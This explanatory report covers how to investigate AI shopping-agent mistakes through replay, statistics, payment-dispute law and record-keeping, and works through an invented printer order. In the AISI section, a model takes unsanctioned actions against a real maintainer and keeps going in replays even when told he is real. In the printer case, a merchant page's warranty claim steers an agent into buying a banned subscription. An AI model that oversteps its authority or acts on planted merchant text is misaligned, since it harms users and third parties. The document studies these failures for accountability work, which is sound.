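On data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called a tool to escalate the problem to a person in only one. GPT-OSS 20B reached different decisions after the same sequence of tools in three compliance cases.

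For the printer order, a reviewer should therefore compare the tool calls in each replay as well as the final baskets. The agent might buy the bundle in two replays but open the terms of the ink plan in only one. The reviewer could see that difference from the tool names, but would need the arguments and results to check whether the agent looked up the right plan. Khatchadourian's logs did not consistently preserve those arguments and results.

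The percentages describe older models and can't be compared directly across rows. The Qwen and GPT-OSS models had eight runs per case and Claude Sonnet 4 had three, and more runs give more chances for disagreement. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is:

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This comes to 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, although the agent is the same. Some agreement may also have come from the software around the agent, which filled in a default when it could not find a decision in a model's answer. These defaults looked the same as real decisions in the logs.

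Much of the variation between runs comes from sampling. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. A reviewer should use the original temperature, because a lower one could hide a mistake that the agent makes only some of the time.

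Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs. Khatchadourian requested temperature zero and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random choices, for GPT-OSS 20B, and the model still changed its decision in 14% of compliance cases. He did not isolate the cause, but hardware can have this effect. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different number of requests, may add a model's numbers in a different order. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the agent's output depends on that choice.

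The recorded settings can also be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so those runs used its default. A reviewer should compare the logged settings with the request the provider received.

A change of model is harder to correct. The model name in a log may be an alias that later refers to a different version, even if the model runs on the company's own computer. Canale and Soulis could keep the versions of open-weight models fixed, but not the versions of models they used through a provider. If the provider has withdrawn the version that placed the printer order, a replay with its successor can show whether the fault is still likely, but is poor evidence of why the original model placed the order.

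The shop may also have rewritten its page, sold out of the printer or stopped adding the ink plan by default since the purchase. For pages the agent opened in the original run, the reviewer can use the saved tool results. If the replayed agent opens the terms and the original agent did not, the reviewer needs a copy from the day of the purchase, perhaps from the merchant. Today's terms could lead the agent to avoid the plan for a reason that did not exist when it placed the order.

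When a capable agent's run is replayed, the fault may not recur. In 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, Canale and Soulis found three recurring failures by Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent they used. In placebo replays, the agent completed those tasks 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. A fault that appears in 5% of replays has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 20 replays. Twenty correct purchases would therefore not rule out the original mistake, and without any faults to compare against, reviewers could not tell whether a change prevents it.

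### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

A government investigation shows how replay can test an agent's stated reason. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against a real software maintainer during a security test, while describing the maintainer as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI researchers then replayed the run to test whether better information would have changed the model's conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported the results on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

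The researchers summarized the run up to just before a harmful step, using the same process as the original test. They added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied its tool results. They ran 25 replays for each number of statements, including zero as the comparison.

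The added statements did not make the model continue less often. Even with all 16, it continued in every replay. When the researchers gave the model the same summaries and questioned it directly, it increasingly answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. Explicitly telling the model not to proceed had much more effect, but it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

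Supplying the information did not change the conduct, so a lack of information is a poor explanation for it. The replays do not settle whether the model's belief mattered, because while working on the task it often still concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that did not support this. One reason was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a real programmer's project might just as easily contain. The comparable finding in a payment review would be that an agent buys the ink plan even when its context states that the plan is a subscription, and correctly calls it a subscription when asked.

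Condensing the context had introduced words such as "persona" for real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording in the summaries for every replay, including the comparison set. This helped isolate the effect of the added statements but made the replays less like the original incident. A payment reviewer should record each correction made to a condensed context, because the faulty wording may itself have been a cause.

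Agents may also notice that a replay is artificial. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In a related set of simulated tests, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A shopping agent might notice that a stub returns the same order number every time and be less careful with the money. Placebo replays have the same problem because they use the same stub. The stub's replies need to look like the real shop's.

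Interpreting the rate requires knowing where the replays started. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of the 43 original test runs, far less often than it continued in the replays. The figures are compatible, because the replays began when the model was already about to take a harmful step. A replay from just before the printer order would show how likely the agent was to complete the purchase from that point. To learn how often the user's request leads to such a purchase, the reviewer would have to replay the run from the request.

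### Repairs, causes and interactions

A change can prevent a fault without correcting its original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the amount at step 40. Both corrections count under causal repair, even though the skipped policy explains the wrong amount and not the reverse.

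A diagnosing model can find a repair without knowing what the agent missed. In 33 of the failures, the task included images, such as photographed forms, and in 17 of these the agent never opened any of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cannot process images, still scored +42.4 points on the 33 failures, about the same as on the others. A good repair was often just to make the agent open an image.

The same is true of a spending limit. A payment tool that rejected any total over $250 would have stopped the printer order whether the agent had misread the request, followed the old note or believed the shop's page. Adding the limit would be a sensible repair, but its success in a replay would not favour any of these explanations. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to change something that matters under only one of them, such as removing the note while leaving the user's message and the shop's page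 as they were.

Changing one thing at a time can still mislead when causes interact. Suppose the reviewer suspects both the note and the page. The table gives the rate of wrong purchases in two extreme cases:

| In the context | If both are needed | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Note only | 0% | 100% |
| Page only | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

If both causes are needed, removing either one stops every wrong purchase, and a reviewer who tested only the note would conclude that it was the only cause. If either cause is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so a reviewer who tested each separately would wrongly rule out both.

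Causal Agent Replay, a method that Canale and Soulis describe, divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. With v as the rate of wrong purchases, the note's share is:

½ [v(note only) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(page only)]

This gives the note and the page 50 percentage points each in both columns. The division is fair, but it doesn't show whether the provider has to fix one or both. If both are needed to cause the fault, fixing either one prevents it, but if either is enough, the provider has to fix both. The reviewer should therefore report the rates for all four combinations. Each further suspect doubles the number of combinations, so five suspects would need 32 sets of replays.

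Some failed runs contain several separate mistakes, so replacing a single action can't correct them all. In ReplayRCA, the average causal repair was +13.4 points for runs with three or more kinds of error, compared with +73.5 points for runs with only a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. When each change has only a small effect, the reviewer may therefore have found one of several real faults.

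Replay measures what an agent tends to do in a situation, and a review concerns one purchase that has already happened. The rates do allow a limited conclusion about that purchase. Let p₀ be the rate of the fault in placebo replays and p₁ the rate after the reviewer removes a suspected cause. The share of faults in the placebo replays that would not have occurred without the suspected cause is at least:

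(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

If the rates are 80% and 20%, the share is at least 75%. That figure applies to the original fault only if the original run was equivalent to another placebo replay, with the same model, settings, context and tool results. Small samples make both rates uncertain, and a context rebuilt from incomplete logs weakens the comparison further.

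## What a payment dispute has to establish, and who holds the records

To decide a dispute over the printer order, a bank has to establish whether the customer authorised the charge, which it can do without replaying the agent's run. In the United States, authorisation depends mainly on whether the customer gave the agent access to the account. The agent's reasons matter more when the user, the provider and the merchant argue over who should bear the loss.

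### Debit cards and bank accounts in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumer bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or code. The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

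The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes official comments on the rule. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. Someone who lent a cousin a debit card to buy a $250 printer would therefore be liable for a $318 charge, whatever the cousin's reasons.

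How the rule applies to software is less clear. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* define a person as a natural person or an organisation. If an agent is not a person, the user arguably started the payment, using the agent as a tool. If the agent's provider counts as the person who started it, the user gave the provider access. Either way, the user would probably lose a dispute with the bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's analysis, describes this part of the law as largely settled.

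Fraud can change the outcome because, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer who was tricked into sharing account details has not furnished access. A user who typed bank details into a fake shopping agent would have a good claim, but a user whose genuine agent was misled by a shop page would fit this exception less easily.

### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a wider test of authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority comes from what the cardholder led others to believe. In the printer case, the user's message limited the agent's actual authority to spending up to $250, with no subscription. The merchant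 saw only a signed mandate for up to $350, and could argue that this gave the agent apparent authority to place the order.

State law decides whether such authority exists, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*. As with debit cards, a cardholder who lets someone use a card is liable if that person exceeds the permission. If the person had no authority, the cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing for an internet order placed with only the details printed on the card. The user could therefore owe $318 or nothing, depending on whether the agent exceeded its authority or had none. As of October 2025, courts had yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine.

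An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must first conduct a reasonable investigation. The CFPB suggests steps such as comparing the purchase with earlier spending, checking the delivery address and asking what authority the person using the card had. A printer delivered to the user's home would look normal on the first two checks. Asking about authority could reveal the $250 message, but none of the suggested steps specifically involves obtaining the agent's trace.

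Credit cardholders also have a remedy that does not depend on whether the agent had authority. If the merchant refuses to resolve a complaint, the cardholder can raise any claim they have against the merchant, such as a misleading description of the ink plan, against the card issuer. The claim cannot exceed the amount still owed on the purchase when the cardholder first complains, so a cardholder who pays the bill before complaining can lose this right.

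Companies have less protection when they pay by bank transfer. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Goodwin notes that this applies even to an unauthorised order.

### New terms at American banks

Several large banks have added terms about AI agents to their customer agreements. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says the bank may treat requests from a customer's third-party AI tools as the customer's own. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that the terms took effect on 24 November 2026 and leave customers responsible even when the agent makes a mistake. Citi's terms go further and hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026),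 *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

Such terms may not settle a dispute, because the statute behind Regulation E does not let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. A customer could raise this objection if a bank relied on its terms to charge them for a hacker's transfers. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

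Some banks also restrict agents' access. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence may have to bear the whole loss. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain similar rules.

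These rules may still not cover the printer order, because a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Customers must approve the specific amount and payee for most online payments in Europe, for example with a fingerprint and a phone. A user who approved $318 to the shop would have authorised the payment, even if the approval screen didn't show an ink plan.

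The directive also lets a customer reclaim a payment authorised through a merchant if they didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. An agent's purchase under an open mandate might qualify, but a customer who had signed a $350 limit would struggle to argue that a $318 charge was unexpected.

British credit card users have two further protections under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. They are generally not liable when someone who is not acting as their agent uses the credit facility, although courts would have to decide how that applies to software. For many purchases priced above £100, the card issuer shares the merchant's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract.

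### Card-network disputes

When a card issuer refunds a customer, it can often pass the loss to the merchant's bank, which can pass it to the merchant. This is called a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the merchant can contest a claim of unauthorised use by providing evidence that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated. AP2's mandates could provide this evidence.

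The issuer files the dispute under a reason code. Visa has separate codes for card-not-present fraud, an incorrect amount, duplicate processing, misrepresentation and goods that do not match their description. The printer order fits none of these codes well, because the merchant charged the agreed total and delivered what the agent ordered. The user would need evidence that the page was misleading or that the agent lacked authority. The new network rules that Goodwin describes cover registration, authentication, spending controls and record-keeping, but the firm mentions no reason code for an agent that exceeded its instructions.

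Goodwin also warns merchants about customers who dislike what an agent chose but report a delivery problem instead. Large merchants may be able to pass such losses to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power. A trace proving that the user had asked for the disputed product could protect a small merchant, if the merchant could obtain it.

### When the agent's reasons matter

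The rules that divide losses between customers and banks do not settle claims between a user and the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide those claims case by case, according to what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In the printer case, the user would have a strong claim against the provider because they set explicit limits, even though the mandate helps the merchant and the bank.

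Unstated requirements are harder to establish. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags before a connection. The user could argue that any ticket has to be usable. Evidence that the agent noticed the short connection and ignored it would support a different complaint from evidence that the airline's page gave the wrong connection time.

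The reason an agent made a payment can also help show negligence. If the scaffold dropped the user's limits from a summary, and the provider had seen the same fault in other purchases, the user could argue that the provider should have fixed it. The negligence claim would be weaker if the model misread an unusual request despite reasonable checks.

If a merchant manipulates an agent into making a purchase, the user may have a better argument for a refund if the agent paid by credit card. The CFPB's comment on Regulation E covers a person who obtained the access device through fraud, while its comment on Regulation Z also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A shop that hid instructions to an agent in its page might fall under only the Regulation Z wording. Proof that the hidden text caused the purchase, perhaps from replays with and without it, would then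 matter to the refund as well as to the repair.

At a November 2026 conference of the Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports the panel's concern that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Under the attorney's rule, users would not have to prove negligence, but someone would still have to establish what the instructions were.

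### Who can obtain the records

The parties hold different parts of the evidence, and the user often has no direct right to the most informative part:

| Record | Main holder | Ways to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | User and agent provider | The user's own copy; a data access request in the EU or UK; a court order |
| Full context, tool calls and reasoning | Agent provider | A court order, a regulator with authority over the provider, or a contract |
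| Basket, terms and product page | Merchant | A chargeback, if the merchant contests it; a court order |
| Payment mandate and receipt | Payment companies | Network dispute procedures or a court order |
| Charge and authorisation request | Issuing bank | The user's statement; a request for the documents behind the bank's decision |
| Activations | Whoever holds the exact model and context | Usually only with the holder's cooperation |

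Data protection law in the EU and UK lets people request copies of their personal data, which would normally include their conversation with an agent. The right does not clearly cover every standing instruction or piece of scaffold code, and a provider can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A court can order wider disclosure, but suing over an $89 ink plan would cost far more than the plan.

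A court order also comes too late if the provider has already deleted the log. In US federal courts, a party generally has to preserve electronic records once it can foresee litigation, so a provider that deletes logs on a fixed schedule before anyone complains usually hasn't broken that duty.

### Which record-keeping duties reach a shopping agent

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. Luitel reports that it would generally require "custodial user agents" (agents whose authority is transparent, documented, limited and revocable) to keep real-time records of their actions for users. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving delegation and keeping auditable records. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

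Even if it passes, a record of actions may not contain the context or the model's reasoning. NIST's existing work on agent identity would not quickly fill the gap either. According to Luitel, NIST's February 2026 draft paper proposes to start with agents inside organisations and leave public-facing and individual agents for later.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ordinary shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither article would normally apply to the agent in the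 printer case.

American bank supervisors replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk in April 2026. Ren and colleagues report that the new texts, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, exclude generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance concerns banks' own use of models, so a technology company's shopping agent would probably fall outside it anyway.

| Rule | Does it reach a household shopping agent? |
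|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Not unless Congress passes it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Not normally, because shopping is not a listed high-risk use |
| US bank model-risk guidance | No |
| Regulations E and Z | They require banks and card issuers to keep evidence of compliance for two years, but do not require an agent trace |
| Visa's rules for agent providers | Yes, for payments they cover |

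Visa's rules are the most direct of these. Goodwin reports that they require providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and preserve records and transaction details. Providers owe these duties to the network, so a user may not be able to enforce them. Meeting them also does not protect a provider from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

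Ren and colleagues note that EU rules require investment firms to test their trading algorithms and keep records of what the algorithms do. The EU's markets regulator also holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it obtains from others. Unlike these firms, a household user has no compliance department to demand logs from an agent's provider.

### The case for wider duties

Complaint deadlines are a practical reason to require longer log retention. American consumers generally have 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error under Regulation E or Regulation Z. In the EU and UK, customers can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A log kept for only 30 days would be deleted before any of these deadlines, while a requirement to keep purchase logs for 13 months would cover them all.

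A second argument is that the provider controls both the agent and the best evidence of the agent's mistakes, and has little commercial reason to preserve evidence against itself. A rule that presumed in the user's favour when a required log was missing would give the provider a reason to keep its logs.

The storage cost is modest for most household purchases. If an agent calls the model 20 times with an average context of 50,000 tokens, the inputs total a million tokens, or about four megabytes of plain text. Much of this text repeats from one call to the next, so a provider could store less. Keeping old model versions available, securing the logs and answering requests would cost more. If the duty covered only runs that end in a payment, providers would not have to keep every product search.

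Privacy is a stronger objection to a 13-month duty. Legislators could limit the duty to the user's instruction, the approved limits, the final context and the tool calls that led to the payment. That would have preserved the most useful evidence in the printer case, but the final context may still contain private emails or old memories.

Providers can also object that full traces reveal their standing instructions and the design of their scaffolds. An independent examiner could read the traces in confidence and give the parties only the relevant findings. Redacting the instructions and scaffold details altogether would be risky, since a faulty standing instruction may have caused the wrong purchase. Someone would have to pay the examiner even when the disputed charge was small.

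## The printer case reviewed step by step

Suppose an independent examiner obtains every record of the printer order, including the full trace. The examiner has to explain how a user who set a limit of $250 and ruled out subscriptions came to pay $318. The trace and the replay results below are invented, like the case itself. The examiner works in this order:

1. Preserve the records before anyone questions the agent.
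2. Put the events in one timeline.
3. Join the trace to the payment records by their identifiers.
4. Compare the user's instruction with the mandate, and the mandate with the charge.
5. List the possible causes of each difference.
6. Test those causes, first against the records and then by replay.
7. Grade each finding by its evidence.

### Preserving the records

Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor, Matt Smith, began by asking his agent why it had ordered 72 eggs. The agent replied that it could find no note explaining the choice of four cartons, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith said the list didn't include eggs, the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason. Because its explanation changed as soon as he contradicted it, its answers are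 poor evidence of what happened when it filled the basket.

Questioning the agent can also alter the evidence. If someone complains to the agent about the price, it may update its notes and overwrite the misleading one. As Gruber and Hilgert describe, OpenClaw stores text in a search database as well as in its memory files. An examiner should copy both, because a difference between them could show that a note has changed.

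The examiner next asks the provider to suspend deletion of the trace, and asks the merchant for the signed checkout and the version of the product page that the agent received. A shop that personalises its pages may show the examiner different text from what it sent the agent. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording what information a tool had for personalisation, such as the user's location or history. In this case the provider kept the complete model input at every step and each tool result, and it still has the same model version.

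### The timeline

The order was placed on 20 November 2026. The merchant's clock runs about 30 seconds ahead of the agent's, so the examiner subtracts 30 seconds from the merchant's times before merging the records.

| Step | Time (UTC) | Event | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:40:08 | The user asks for a printer for at most $250 delivered, with no subscription | Trace; user's phone |
| 2 | 13:40:15 | The agent reads a stored note, "equipment budget $350" | Trace; memory file |
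| 3 | 13:40:31 | The agent drafts a mandate for up to $350 of "printers and printing supplies" and shows it to the user | Trace |
| 3 | 13:40:52 | The user signs the mandate | Open mandate |
| 4 | 13:44:10 | The agent searches three shops | Trace |
| 5 | 13:51:37 | The agent compares six printers | Trace |
| 6 | 13:58:02 | The agent puts a printer in the basket for $229, delivery included | Trace; merchant's basket log |
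| 7 | 14:01:10 | The agent opens a merchant page with a sentence saying that the warranty requires the ink plan | Trace; merchant's copy of the page |
| 8 | 14:01:44 | The agent checks the delivery date | Trace |
| 9 | 14:02:36 | The agent adds the ink plan for $89, giving "needed for warranty" as its reason | Trace; merchant's basket log |
| 10 | 14:03:20 | The agent submits the order for $318, and the shop accepts two seconds later | Trace; signed checkout; receipts |
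| | 22 November | The bank posts the charge | Card statement |

The basket complied with the user's instruction until step 9, but the mandate had been too loose since step 3. The agent did not open the warranty page until 20 minutes after the user signed. The two mistakes therefore need separate explanations.

### Joining the records

The tool call at step 10, `call_41`, contains the checkout number `c-1093`. The merchant supplies the signed checkout with that number, and the examiner computes its hash. That hash, which AP2's *Checkout Mandate* calls `checkout_hash`, also identifies the checkout in the Payment Mandate.

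From there, the examiner can follow the processor's receipt to the payment number and, through the card network's confirmation number, to the bank's entry. The examiner finds one successful payment receipt and one charge, so the user did not pay twice. The closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate, which the examiner can use to trace the payment back to the $350 limit at step 3.

No identifier connects the stored note to the mandate. The trace shows that the agent read the note 16 seconds before it produced the draft, and that the two figures match. The replays are needed to test whether the note had any effect.

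### Comparing the instruction, the mandate and the charge

| | Instruction | Mandate | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | At most $250 delivered | At most $350 | $318 |
| Goods | One printer | Printers and printing supplies | One printer at $229 and one ink plan at $89 |
| Subscriptions | None | No limit | One |

The mandate departs from the instruction in every row, while the charge stays within the mandate.

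A correct ceiling would not have enforced the ban on subscriptions. With a $150 printer, the same ink plan would have brought the total to $239, which a $250 mandate permits. A list of acceptable printers would have caught the plan, but it could fail if the shop sold a printer and a plan together under one identifier and the agent put that identifier on the list.

The comparison reduces the dispute to two questions: why the draft had a ceiling of $350, and why the agent added the plan.

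### Listing the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues group causes into the system, the context and the agent's own errors, which helps the examiner avoid stopping at the first plausible explanation. A cause can belong to more than one category. For example, the old note is part of the context, but the decision to store budgets in memory without an expiry date is part of the system's design. Ezell and colleagues suggest using whichever category best helps identify a remedy.

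| Possible cause | What it would explain | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| The user raised the budget and forgot | The $350 ceiling | Neither the trace nor the user's phone has such a message |
| Conversion code added $100 | The $350 ceiling | The model's own draft already had $350 |
| The merchant's page suggested a higher budget | The $350 ceiling | The agent opened the page after the user had signed |
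| The model misread the request | The $350 ceiling | Undecided |
| The model took the figure from the stored note | The $350 ceiling | Undecided |
| The scaffold lost the user's limits | Either mistake | Both limits are in the model's input at steps 3 and 9 |
| The shop added the plan by default | The ink plan | The basket held only the printer until the agent's call at step 9 |
| The warranty sentence persuaded the model | The ink plan | Undecided |
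| The model would have chosen the plan anyway | The ink plan | Undecided |

The examiner can rule out five of the nine causes from the records, before running any replays. This depends on the trace being complete, which is why the copy of the conversation on the user's phone and the merchant's basket log are valuable. For each pair of the remaining causes, a replay with one piece of text removed should give different results depending on which cause is right. For example, if the model misread "$250", it should still draft the wrong ceiling when the note is removed.

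### Replaying the two decisions

To test the warranty sentence, the examiner restarts the agent just before step 9, with saved tool results and a stub in place of the payment tool. Ten replays use the original page, and ten use a copy without the sentence. To test the note, the examiner restarts the agent just before step 3, ten times with the note in its context and ten times without it.

The examiner decides beforehand what counts as an addition, how many replays to run and what to do if one crashes. Fixing the number of replays avoids the temptation to stop as soon as the results support the favoured theory. The examiner replaces a crashed replay with a new one, much as Canale and Soulis excluded failed runs that had ended in technical errors.

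| Text removed | Outcome counted | With the text | Without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty sentence | The agent adds the ink plan | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Stored note | The draft ceiling is $350 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All ten drafts without the note had a ceiling of $250, so the agent could read the user's limit correctly.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such gaps. The agent added the plan in nine of the 20 replays in the warranty test. If the sentence made no difference, those nine additions could fall anywhere among the 20 replays with equal probability. The number of ways to choose nine replays from 20 is:

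C(20, 9) = 167,960

In C(10, 8) × C(10, 1) = 450 of these ways, eight additions fall in the group with the sentence and one falls in the other group. In another 10 ways, all nine fall in the group with the sentence, which is a more extreme result. A two-sided test also counts the 460 ways that are equally lopsided in the opposite direction:

p = 920 / 167,960 ≈ 0.005

Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large about once in 180 such tests. The note test also has nine positive results among 20 replays, but all nine fall in one group. Only 10 arrangements put all nine in the first group and 10 put them in the second, so p = 20 / 167,960, or about 0.0001. Both figures give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the sentence or note had no effect, not the probability that it had no effect.

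An examiner who tests many suspects will eventually find a large gap by chance. To account for this, Canale and Soulis used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Even if the examiner had tested five suspects, the corrected p-values for the note and the sentence would be about 0.0006 and 0.02, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

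Ten replays per group are enough to detect an effect this large but too few to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% for eight additions in ten replays, and below 1% to 45% for one in ten, so the true rates could be much closer together than 80% and 10%. With five replays per group, four additions against one would have given a p-value of about 0.21, and the examiner could not have drawn a firm conclusion.

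The replays indicate that the agent added the plan because of the sentence on the merchant's page, and that the stored note is why the mandate did not stop the $318 charge. Without the sentence, the agent would most likely have bought only the printer, for $229. The mandate would have had a $250 ceiling without the note, so the processor would have refused the $318 payment.

The provider should still correct both problems, because either could cause trouble in a later purchase. It could attach a date and a purpose to each stored budget and have the agent ask the user when a note conflicts with a new message. It could also require the agent to check with the user before accepting a merchant's claim that an extra product is necessary.

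### Two shorter reviews

A reviewer with only the mandates and receipts could answer all three questions that Kaushik expects fraud teams and regulators to ask. The user authorised up to $350, the agent was free to buy printers and supplies, and the transaction stayed within those bounds. The transaction would also pass all five dispute checks in the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The reviewer would probably find no fault, or blame the user for signing. The note would remain in the agent's memory, and the user's next equipment purchase could start with the same $350 ceiling.

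A reviewer who relied on the agent's stated reason would get closer. "Needed for warranty" points to the merchant's page, and the replays confirm that the page mattered. But the reason omits the stored note, the $250 limit and the ban on subscriptions, so the reviewer would probably blame only the shop and never ask why the mandate had allowed the charge.

In its stated reason, the agent also treats the merchant's claim as fact. The examiner has to compare that claim with the manufacturer's warranty. If the warranty has no such condition, the merchant misdescribed the plan. If it does, the agent should have chosen another printer or asked the user, since the instruction ruled out the plan either way.

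The reason also does not explain why the warranty outweighed the ban. The replay results would be the same whether the agent did not recognise the ink plan as a subscription or recognised the conflict and put the warranty first.

### What remains unproven

The replays cannot prove what caused the run that charged the user. The agent added the plan in one replay without the sentence, so it might have done the same in the original run. If the observed rates are accurate, at least (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 87.5%, of the additions with the sentence present depended on it. With only ten replays per group, the true share could be much lower. The examiner can report that the sentence probably led to this purchase and that the note probably led to this ceiling.

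The records also cannot prove that the user read the limit before signing. The trace contains the confirmation message that AP2 requires: "Printer and printing supplies, up to $350." The user signed 21 seconds after the agent displayed it, which was long enough to read it, but may have approved it out of habit. AP2's Payment Mandate has an optional field, `risk_data`, for risk signals that the trusted surface collects. A provider could use it to record how long the limit stayed on the screen, though even a long display would not prove that the user noticed it.

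### Graded findings

The strongest evidence establishes the payment, while the explanation of the agent's conduct rests on re-performance.

| Finding | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The user paid $318 once | Bank entry and processor's receipt | External confirmation |
| The order contained a $229 printer and an $89 ink plan | Checkout signed by the merchant | External confirmation |
| The mandate allowed up to $350 | Signed mandate, from the processor's copy | External confirmation |
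| The user asked for at most $250 and no subscription | Trace, matching the message on the user's phone | Internal record, with support from the user's copy |
| The agent read the stored note before drafting the mandate | Trace | Internal record |
| Both of the user's limits were in the context when the agent added the plan | Complete model input at step 9 | Internal record |
| The stored note leads the agent to draft a $350 ceiling | Replays: 9 of 10 with the note, 0 of 10 without | Re-performance |
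| The warranty sentence leads the agent to add the plan | Replays: 8 of 10 with the sentence, 1 of 10 without | Re-performance |
| The agent added the plan because it was "needed for warranty" | Reason given at step 9; the replays support the influence of the page | Agent's own account, partly supported by re-performance |
| The note and the sentence caused this particular charge | Inference from the replays | Probable, not proven |
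| The user read the $350 limit before signing | Signature 21 seconds after the agent displayed the limit | Not proven |
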